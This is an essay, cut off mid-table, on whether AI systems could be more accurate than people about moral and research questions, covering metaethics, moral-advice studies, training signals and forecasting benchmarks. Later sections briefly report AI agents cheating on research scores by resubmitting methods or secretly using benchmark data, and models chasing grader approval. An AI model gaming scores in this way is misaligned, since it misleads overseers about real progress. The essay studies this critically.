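Realists think that moral claims report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example that "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise" reports a fact just as "Nyx is a black cat" does. Many realists add that these facts don't depend on anyone's opinion. Dancy's *Moral realism* (2011) illustrates this with a bomb, which would still be dangerous even if everyone agreed that it was safe. Accuracy would then mean the same thing in morality as it does in physics. Everyone could be wrong, and an AI system could be much more accurate than people.

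How a machine might find moral facts depends on what kind of facts they are. Some realists identify goodness with something science can study, such as whatever satisfies the desires we want to have. That could be true even though the meaning of "good" doesn't reveal it, just as the meaning of "water" doesn't reveal that water is H₂O. If they are right, an AI system could gather evidence about what is good. Other realists believe moral facts lie outside nature and have no physical effects. No instrument could detect them, so a machine would have to rely on reasoning, as people do.

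Critics object that evolution shaped moral thinking to promote cooperation, whether or not the resulting beliefs were true. A model that learned morality from human writing would presumably absorb any errors this caused. Realists reply that evolved minds have also discovered abstract physics and mathematics, so an evolutionary origin doesn't by itself discredit a belief.

Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains. The constructivist Christine Korsgaard holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Immanuel Kant's procedure was to ask whether everyone could act on the same principle. Borrowing money on a false promise fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe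 promises.

On this account, a model of morality is more accurate the closer its answers are to those the procedure would produce if carried out properly. Machines might carry out the procedure better than people do, as they already do with long division. But constructivists disagree about the right conditions for the procedure, and an AI system that followed the wrong procedure flawlessly would still get wrong answers.

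For relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group. Jane's claim may be true by her standards and false by Eric's. Whether an AI system could be more accurate than Jane about her claim depends on what a standard is. If "wrong" just means "I disapprove of it", Jane can hardly be mistaken, and the system could at best match her. But if her standard is a principle, such as never causing needless suffering, she might misapply it because she doesn't know how farms treat hens. A well-informed system could know better than Jane what her principle requires.

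Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes, not beliefs about facts. A. J. Ayer held an early version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, he thought that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. If so, a moral sentence can't be close to the facts or far from them. However, van Roojen (2015), in *Expressivism*, reports that most current expressivists want to vindicate ordinary moral talk, which includes calling moral claims true. On such a view, someone who calls an AI system's verdict accurate is mostly endorsing it. If the system were better informed and more consistent than any person, people who value those qualities might endorse its verdicts more often, but they would not be measuring how close its verdicts were to any facts.

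Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to report facts, but think there are no such facts. They regard "stealing is wrong" roughly as an atheist regards "God loves you". If they are right, an accurate model of morality is possible but trivial. A one-line program that rejected every claim that something is wrong or obligatory would get a perfect score. Nearly everyone would score lower, and a superintelligence could only match it.

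### Moral questions without answers

Realists can accept that some moral questions have no answer. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that realism is the claim that some objective moral truths exist, not that all moral truths are objective. A realist could be certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong and still doubt that there is an exact number of lives that must be at stake to justify breaking a promise. The concept may be vague there, or the goods may have no ranking, as with careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

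In such cases the accurate reply is that there is no answer, but a system trained to give a single probability that each act is wrong could not express this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a difficulty for realists who explain moral disputes by saying that the disputed questions have no determinate answer. The questions that seem most vague are not generally the ones people argue about most fiercely. If there were no answer about abortion, we might expect careful philosophers to notice this and stop holding firm views. This seems a good reason to doubt that indeterminacy explains most moral disputes, but it is weaker evidence about any particular one, since philosophers disagree even about whether "is this man tall?" always has an answer.

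### Does disagreement show that there is no moral truth?

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that nothing is good or bad by nature, because people disagree about what is good and bad. But people have also disagreed about the age of the Earth, which has one. A more careful version of the argument is:

1. If a moral claim is true, people in favourable conditions would come to agree on it.
2. On some moral questions, people would still disagree in the best possible conditions.

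Therefore no answer to those questions is true.

The best-known evidence for the second premise is a study by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. They found that some kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and attributed this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced this culture to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violent revenge discouraged cattle thieves. The philosopher John Doris and his colleagues argue that the two groups don't seem to disagree about any non-moral fact, so their moral disagreement might survive ideal conditions. They admit that this is tentative, and the study didn't have Southerners and Northerners spend years examining their views.

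Realists have other explanations for disagreement. People may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether executions deter murder. Self-interest makes people resist conclusions that would condemn their own behaviour. Derek Parfit added that people have reasoned about morality independently of religion for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. These explanations are plausible, but they make the second premise very hard to test. Philosophers do not agree on which conditions count as ideal, so a realist can always blame a dispute on some remaining flaw.

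A realist can also reject the first premise and say that some moral truths are beyond human reach. Few want to say this about all moral truths, since unknowable moral facts would be of little use to anyone. The claim is more plausible for some of the highly general questions that divide philosophers. If it is true, machines might have the most room to surpass people on those questions, but people would also be least able to tell whether they had.

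The argument may also prove too much, because philosophers disagree persistently about whether numbers exist and about whether this argument succeeds. If lasting disagreement rules out a true answer, there may be no truth about the argument's own premises. The error theorist John Mackie thought morality was different because moral codes reflect ways of life, whereas scientists disagree because they lack evidence. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. That could be true whether or not there is a moral fact about monogamy.

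The argument from disagreement also doesn't apply to every moral question, since almost everyone agrees that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children. Disagreement is a better reason to be modest about our moral views than to deny that there are moral truths. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that people don't know the answer to a contested question if they have no more reason to think their opponent is mistaken than to think they are mistaken themselves.

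### A perfect predictor of ideal opinion

Imagine a system that correctly predicts every verdict each person would reach after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, unlimited time and no bias. It predicts that 70% of people would conclude that eating meat is wrong and 30% that it isn't.

| Position | How accurate is the system about whether eating meat is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Realism | Its predictions don't settle this. Unless the question is indeterminate, one group is mistaken, but they don't show which |
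| Constructivism | Completely accurate about what reflection produces, but if reflection is the right procedure, there is no single answer for everyone |
| Relativism | Completely accurate for each person, if the standards that count are the ones people would hold after reflection |
| Expressivism | Completely accurate about people's attitudes, with no further fact to get right |
| Error theory | Completely accurate about people's beliefs, including the mistaken belief of the 70% |

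The model's predictions are the same in every row, so predicting people more accurately could not show which row is correct. Some constructivists would deny that the case is possible. On a Kantian view, the requirements of reason are the same for everyone, so if people still disagreed, someone must have reasoned badly.

A realist can't assume that the 70% are right because they are the majority. If 1,001 people each had an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, but if each had a 45% chance, it would be wrong just as often. Nobody has a record of how often people are right about morality, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. People who grow up in the same culture also don't reach their views independently, as the calculation assumes.

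### Rated wiser than an ethicist

Several experiments have compared AI systems with people as moral advisers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by university students and by GPT-4, without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The 900 raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that nuance was the only measure without a significant difference. In Falk's *Should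 we take moral advice from AIs?*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff says that language models reason about morality far better than the average person.

The word "perceived" in the title of Dillion's paper matters because the raters had no answer key and could judge advice only by their own opinions and by how it read. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that style explains much of GPT-4's advantage. Even if researchers removed every difference in style, high ratings would show only that the advice appealed to the raters. In a society where most people accepted slavery, raters would probably have preferred a polite defence of slavery to advice to free the slaves. A relativist might accept the ratings as evidence of what is right by the raters' standards, but people can also misjudge their own standards.

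Advice can also change people's minds without being good. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas. In one, someone promises to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

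In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI adviser about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the adviser to be useless. For example, it suggested that one person deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this adviser much lower, but there was no evidence that its later advice about the dilemma influenced them less.

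The third experiment gave 663 people selfish advice with one of three kinds of support:

| Support for the advice | Average effect on answers |
|---|---|
| Sensible reasons | More selfish, with no significant difference from giving no reasons |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient | 7 points more generous |

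Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice unless they notice something obviously wrong with it. The later experiments used dilemmas on which advice had already proved persuasive, so they can't show how often people defer on other dilemmas. But advice could move people in either direction. If keeping the promise to the uncle is right, the selfish advice made people's answers less accurate, and their ratings of the adviser would not have prevented this.

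### Testing reasons instead of verdicts

In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed better tests in the journal *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving those answers because of the considerations that matter) (UAB Reporter, 2026). A model may have seen the standard dilemmas in its training data, along with people's comments on them, so the researchers recommend new questions that vary one detail at a time. For example, the verdict on a lie should depend on whether it helps to arrange a surprise party, but not on whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

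Like reordering the facts of a legal dispute, this kind of test can reveal errors without an answer key. The *Nature* paper cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or open-ended. Suppose a model contradicts itself like this on 30% of yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. One of the two answers must be wrong each time, so at least 15% of all its answers are wrong, even if nobody knows which.

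Results so far depend on what researchers choose to measure. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score models on whether they identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice missing information. But *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that this method uses ethicists' answers as the baseline, so it still measures agreement with people, though better-trained ones. That paper proposes testing structural conditions instead, before anyone decides which values a model should have.

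*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) also avoids a human baseline. It tested whether irrelevant changes to a case affected which moral features eight models found in it. The changes altered how many features the models listed but had little effect on their meaning. This is encouraging evidence of stability, but it can't show that the features were the right ones, because a model that always overlooked animal suffering would be just as stable.

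### Deferring to a machine without a record

People readily believe a physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter, but it seems stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because an ethics professor says so. This reluctance would be sensible even if there were moral facts, because a moral expert has no equivalent of a weather forecaster's Brier score. Some philosophers still take it as evidence against moral realism, since if there were moral facts, there could be experts on them. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible.

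Some parts of a moral question involve predictions that can be checked against outcomes. Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. An AI system might predict each patient's chance of survival, and doctors could check such predictions over hundreds of transplants. If the system predicted survival better than the doctors did, they would have good reason to defer to it on that question. But they couldn't use that record to decide whether to favour the younger patient or the one who had waited longer.

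A system might also build a record of accuracy by predicting where a person's thinking will lead. Suppose it predicts what Jane will believe about ten moral questions after she has spent a month on each, and the predictions are sealed so that they can't influence her. If nine turn out to be right, she has evidence that it can predict how her views develop. For a relativist who thinks that Jane's reflective standards are the ones that count, this is close to a record of moral accuracy. To see it that way, a realist would also have to believe that Jane's reflection tends to lead towards the truth, but someone who doubted that reflection does this would have little reason to reflect.

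Success in other subjects gives weaker support. An essay from Forethought, quoted in a reader's comment, considers relying on AI systems' philosophical answers once the systems have done well on questions whose answers can be checked, but it concedes that the two kinds of question may require different ways of reasoning. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* gives a small example of the problem. It found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several became more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge by the total outcome, from one version to the next. Better reasoning might have brought the newer model closer to the truth. Or, as the paper suggests, the model might favour adding up outcomes because respect for rights is harder to turn into a calculation.

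Many philosophers object to moral deference even when the adviser is reliable, because people who defer don't learn to understand moral reasons for themselves. Their objection matters less when a decision is urgent and someone else would suffer from a mistake. People can also often use a machine's advice without deferring to it. For example, if Jane learns from the advice that she has overlooked how her decision affects her sister, she can judge that point herself, so the machine's past reliability hardly matters.

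Deferring to a system is hardest to justify when another system has passed all the same tests and gives a different answer. If one answers that eating meat is wrong, the other answers that it isn't, and Jane can find no flaw in the reasons either gives, she has no more reason to defer to one than to the other.

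## Can a system learn past human level without checkable answers?

Whether training can take an AI system past human level depends on whether developers correct it with human examples, ratings or an automatic check. According to one version of the argument for a human-level cap, systems that only people can correct stop improving at about the level of people. For example, if only people can judge a system's moral advice, training might seem unable to make that advice better than human advice.

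### Three training signals

Imitation trains a system on what people did. A language model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to make the word the writer used more probable. After billions of adjustments, the model's probabilities reflect the habits of the people who wrote the text. If 70% of them answer a question correctly, a perfect imitator will also answer it correctly 70% of the time.

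Ratings are judgements of the system's own answers. Developers usually use them in three steps:

1. The system writes two answers to the same question, and a person or another AI model chooses the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, known as a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The system writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

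In step 2, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that the rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%.

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, the system might attempt a mathematics problem 64 times while a program checks each answer. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. One success in 64 is enough to learn from, even if no person could have solved the problem, but if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce.

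The variant applies most directly to ratings, but even there the limit is what people can recognise, not what they can do. A diner who can't cook can still tell which of two soups is better, and a cook who kept adjusting the recipe to the diner's choices could end up making far better soup than the diner could. The system reaches the ceiling that Silver and Sutton described only when its answers are good for reasons the rater can't see.

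### Learners that surpass their teachers

A system that only imitates people can still become more accurate than any of them. Suppose eleven judges each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which happens about 92% of the time. A model that has learned from all eleven can match the majority's accuracy by always giving its most probable answer.

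*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can outperform its teacher even when it learns from only one. Suppose the teacher knows the answer to every ten-option question but picks an option at random 30% of the time. The teacher is right 73% of the time and gives each wrong answer only 3% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always gives the most common answer will be right every time.

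Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on invented facts. They took the structure of a real database and replaced the names with fictional ones, so no model could have seen the facts before. They then simulated 100 experts who were each right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on paragraphs written by these simulated experts and answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

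This worked because about 20 experts agreed on the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. When the model picked answers in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always giving the most probable one, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model can surpass its teachers without averaging out their errors. It can learn mostly from whoever knows the subject. Suppose lawyers are right about 90% of legal questions and cryptographers about 30%. If both groups write equally often about law, 60% of their answers are right. If lawyers write nine-tenths of the answers, 84% are right. A model can also combine facts that no single teacher knew. One expert may know which town an inventor came from and another which country the town is in, so a model that learned from both could name the inventor's country.

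A learner may also start out knowing more than its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score)

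If the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct answers scored 80%, a share of 0.5 would mean that the student trained by the teacher scored 70%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached a share of 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. At that share, the student did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. But computing the share requires the correct answers, so the agents had a checkable score to guide their search even though the student did not.

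### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging works only on errors that differ from one teacher to the next. Suppose the eleven judges are still right 70% of the time overall, but one question in five contains a trap that misleads most people:

| | One judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of a huge group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| Trap questions | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| All questions | 70% | 81% | 80% |

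The majority is still more accurate than any one judge, but on questions that mislead most judges, adding more judges only makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A model trained on their answers would make the same mistakes, and no one could tell from those answers which questions were misleading.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses automating research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. It argues that even if no AI agent sabotages the work, such research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe. Agents built from one model share its training, and human researchers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people misjudge how far the uncertainties in different pieces of evidence are connected, their overall assessment can be wrong even when each piece is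 sound.

If a question has no correct answer, averaging people's answers can only show what they think. With enough data, a model could learn that raters split 60/40 on a comment, but it could not use their votes to find a better verdict than theirs.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good guide to quality once people make it a target. Suppose an AI system writes explanations that are most useful at three paragraphs. Raters find longer answers more impressive, so they add 4 points for every paragraph:

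| Paragraphs | Usefulness | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |

At first, training on the ratings raises both the rating and the usefulness. After three paragraphs, the rating keeps rising while the usefulness falls, so a developer who saw only the ratings would think the system was still improving.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in language models. They needed to know the true quality of every answer, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained other reward models on its choices. They then trained systems to score well with these imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers simply picked the best of many answers, the true score followed roughly this curve:

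true score = distance × (*a* − *b* × distance)

Distance measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's original ones. The usefulness column above has the same shape, with *a* = 6 and *b* = 1. Larger reward models and more training data let the true score climb higher.

More recently, developers have tried replacing a single overall rating with a rubric, a checklist written for each question. For a question about a headache, the rubric might include asking how long it has lasted and saying when to see a doctor urgently. An AI grader checks each item, and the system's reward depends on how many items its answer satisfies. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues (2025), proposed this for training in subjects that lack an automatic check.

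A grader can check a narrow item more reliably than it can judge overall quality, so rubrics, which are lists of such items, should reduce some errors. But an answer gets no credit for a strength the rubric omits, and a system can learn to satisfy the items without giving a good answer.

Current systems show signs of this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than an experimental result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly. Even when they didn't cheat, the scores often failed to capture what mattered in the research.

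### Where AI systems do well and badly

The current evidence seems at first to strongly support the variant. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the tier saturated, meaning the best models now score too high on it to be told apart.

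AI systems also do well at research when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, try it for about 30 minutes on one chip, see the model's scores on several safety benchmarks, and try again.

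In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal) of the gap to a perfect score. These methods also reduced the faults on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while 28 experienced researchers, who each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, closed 20%.

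The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents needed an average of six hours of testing and revising to overtake the best human ideas. The contest is therefore better evidence of the value of rapid feedback than of who has better first ideas. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents cheated, an example of Goodhart's law. In some of these runs, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and in others it secretly used data from the benchmark.

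Results are much worse when the score comes from expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. An AI system wrote the proposals, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher rated at least two points apart with strong confidence.

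The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

Small differences on this benchmark mean little. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%. The August comparison included 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky. Either way, the models scored well below 77%.

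### Three explanations for the gap

One possibility is that there is no truth about which proposal is better. When the researchers rated proposals alone, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. But discussion helped: among judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 68%. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people had disagreed:

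| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Someone misread the proposal, or both found it confusing | 23% |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work elsewhere | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| Someone didn't know about earlier research | 9% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the original question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

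Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes, such as misreading a proposal or overlooking earlier research, and some comes from different expectations, which experiments could test. Only the differences in weighting clearly resemble the choice between two measures of democracy, where more facts would not produce agreement. The lack of a single correct ranking therefore seems to explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

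Another explanation is that a true answer often exists but costs too much to check. The AI-written proposals were based on human ones that allowed for four months of work and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark on that scale could cost $3 million in computing alone, while a program can check a numerical answer in mathematics almost for free. As Anthropic explains, researchers evaluating models on such tasks have to use human judgement as the ground truth.

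*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) supports this explanation by testing research judgement on experiments small enough to run. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn compared how much computing the models and human experts used to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, but the plausible range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few tasks.

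Models can exceed experts at one kind of research judgement when experiments provide the score. This result isn't directly comparable with TASTE, because the models in Sherburn's test could learn from each result and worked on a fixed problem. Choosing between proposals also means deciding which problem is worth solving.

The remaining explanation is that the models have had too little training or preparation for this task. Some of their errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected most directly.

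A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Giving both more time might change the result. But general improvements to models don't seem to raise scores on this task automatically, since even the newest of the other 18 models scored no higher than guessing might.

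Developers could test this explanation by training a model on thousands of expert choices. If its accuracy on new pairs rose to about 77%, lack of training would have been the main obstacle. They would still not know whether the model could judge research better than people.

Suppose researchers compare pairs of proposals and correctly label the better one in 80% of pairs. A model that always picked the better proposal would match only 80% of the labels, while a model that copied every human mistake would match all of them. Training on the labels would push the better model towards those mistakes. To find out which model was better, researchers would have to carry out some of the proposals. They could save money by testing only pairs on which the two models disagreed.

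In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Because people set that standard, the result is evidence that models still fall short of human judgement on these tasks, but it can't show whether they would stop improving at that level.

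### Answers that arrive later

Forecasts are harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than research proposals. Nobody can check a forecast when a system makes it, but the outcome later provides an answer that doesn't depend on raters' opinions. Developers can then reward a system for a lower Brier score. One outcome is much less informative than one correct proof, though, because chance affects the score. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. A system that says 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one that says 60% will average 0.22, but the second system scores better whenever the event doesn't happen. It would take about 340 independent questions for the first system's average lead to reach twice its standard error.

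Human judgement can reduce this noise without becoming the standard. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to adjust other models' probabilities. For each of 7,824 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, the model learned from both the outcome and the spread of human forecasts or market prices. It separated likely events from unlikely ones better than a version trained on outcomes alone.

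The human forecasts added information about each question, such as whether people broadly agreed on 60% or were divided between 20% and 95%. Training also included the outcomes, so the system could learn to depart from the crowd where the crowd had been wrong. Raters of moral advice or research proposals provide the same kind of information, but without later outcomes to correct them.

The delay still limits what a system can learn. Developers can train it on past events whose outcomes it doesn't already know, and on new questions that will have answers within weeks. They cannot train it on the outcome of a forecast about 2040 until that year. Before then, they can only rely on people's opinions of the forecast or hope that skill at shorter forecasts carries over to longer ones.

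## Are people already near the limit? Forecasting and persuasion

A system that could learn past human level would still gain little if people were already near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are near it in many kinds of work, and their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes two predictions that could test this idea. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

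### Why people might be hard to beat

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks reward fast calculation the way chess does. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They expect a faster or cleverer system to improve little on human forecasting and persuasion, because of irreducible error.

They expect teams of trained people with simple automated tools to be especially hard to beat. An AI system that did better than one untrained person would therefore not refute their view.

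The forecasting writer Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, disputes the claim about speed. He argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, a system built by the company Preseen read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he isn't a neutral observer, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. His argument makes it plausible that speed matters in forecasting, but how much it matters depends on how often the extra research turns up something useful.

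### Machines and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people selected for their record of unusually accurate probability forecasts about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with them on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of the benchmark's questions come from regular data such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the Institute considers them a better test of judgement about one-off events.

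In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

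The people and the machines answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, while AI systems have kept answering new questions since. To compare them on market questions, the benchmark measures each forecaster against the market price:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

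On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100, where lower is better. This gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of about −0.017, compared with −0.022 for Cassi. Cassi's lead of 0.005 is small relative to the uncertainty, since the plausible range for its score alone runs from −0.040 to −0.006.

Most systems did much worse. Of the 527 entries with enough market questions to analyse, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. Dominus found that none had demonstrably beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' lead over the market was also uncertain.

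### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, strongly objected to the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that the Institute compared constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas they normally make and revise forecasts in teams. The company cites research showing that teams consistently beat individuals. This objection is serious here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is specifically about teams.

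The age of the human forecasts also matters because the adjusted scores would mislead if the 2024 questions were unusually easy or hard to beat the market on. Dominus tested for one form of this problem by correcting for how uncertain the market had been about each question. The superforecasters' adjusted score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This suggests that the mix of questions didn't distort the score much, but it can't show how well a team would have done.

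Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Copying would explain why a system is about as accurate as the market, but not how Cassi's system was more accurate, if that lead is real. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

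Another objection came from a superforecaster, who pointed out in a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with enough AI entries, one of them would eventually beat the human score by luck.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 forecasts. It does not appear to have published results by early December.

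The closest recent evidence about superforecasters compares them with a prediction market, not with AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the day before the election, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. (These scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters led either way.) About two-fifths of their lead came from Iowa, where they gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%, so the result is only modest evidence that superforecasters can still improve on a market.

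### A live contest

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. For each team, Metaculus combined the members' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median.

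It then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The third column below shows what each average would mean on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the correct answer a 60% chance.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' chance for the correct answer | Clear win for the professionals? |
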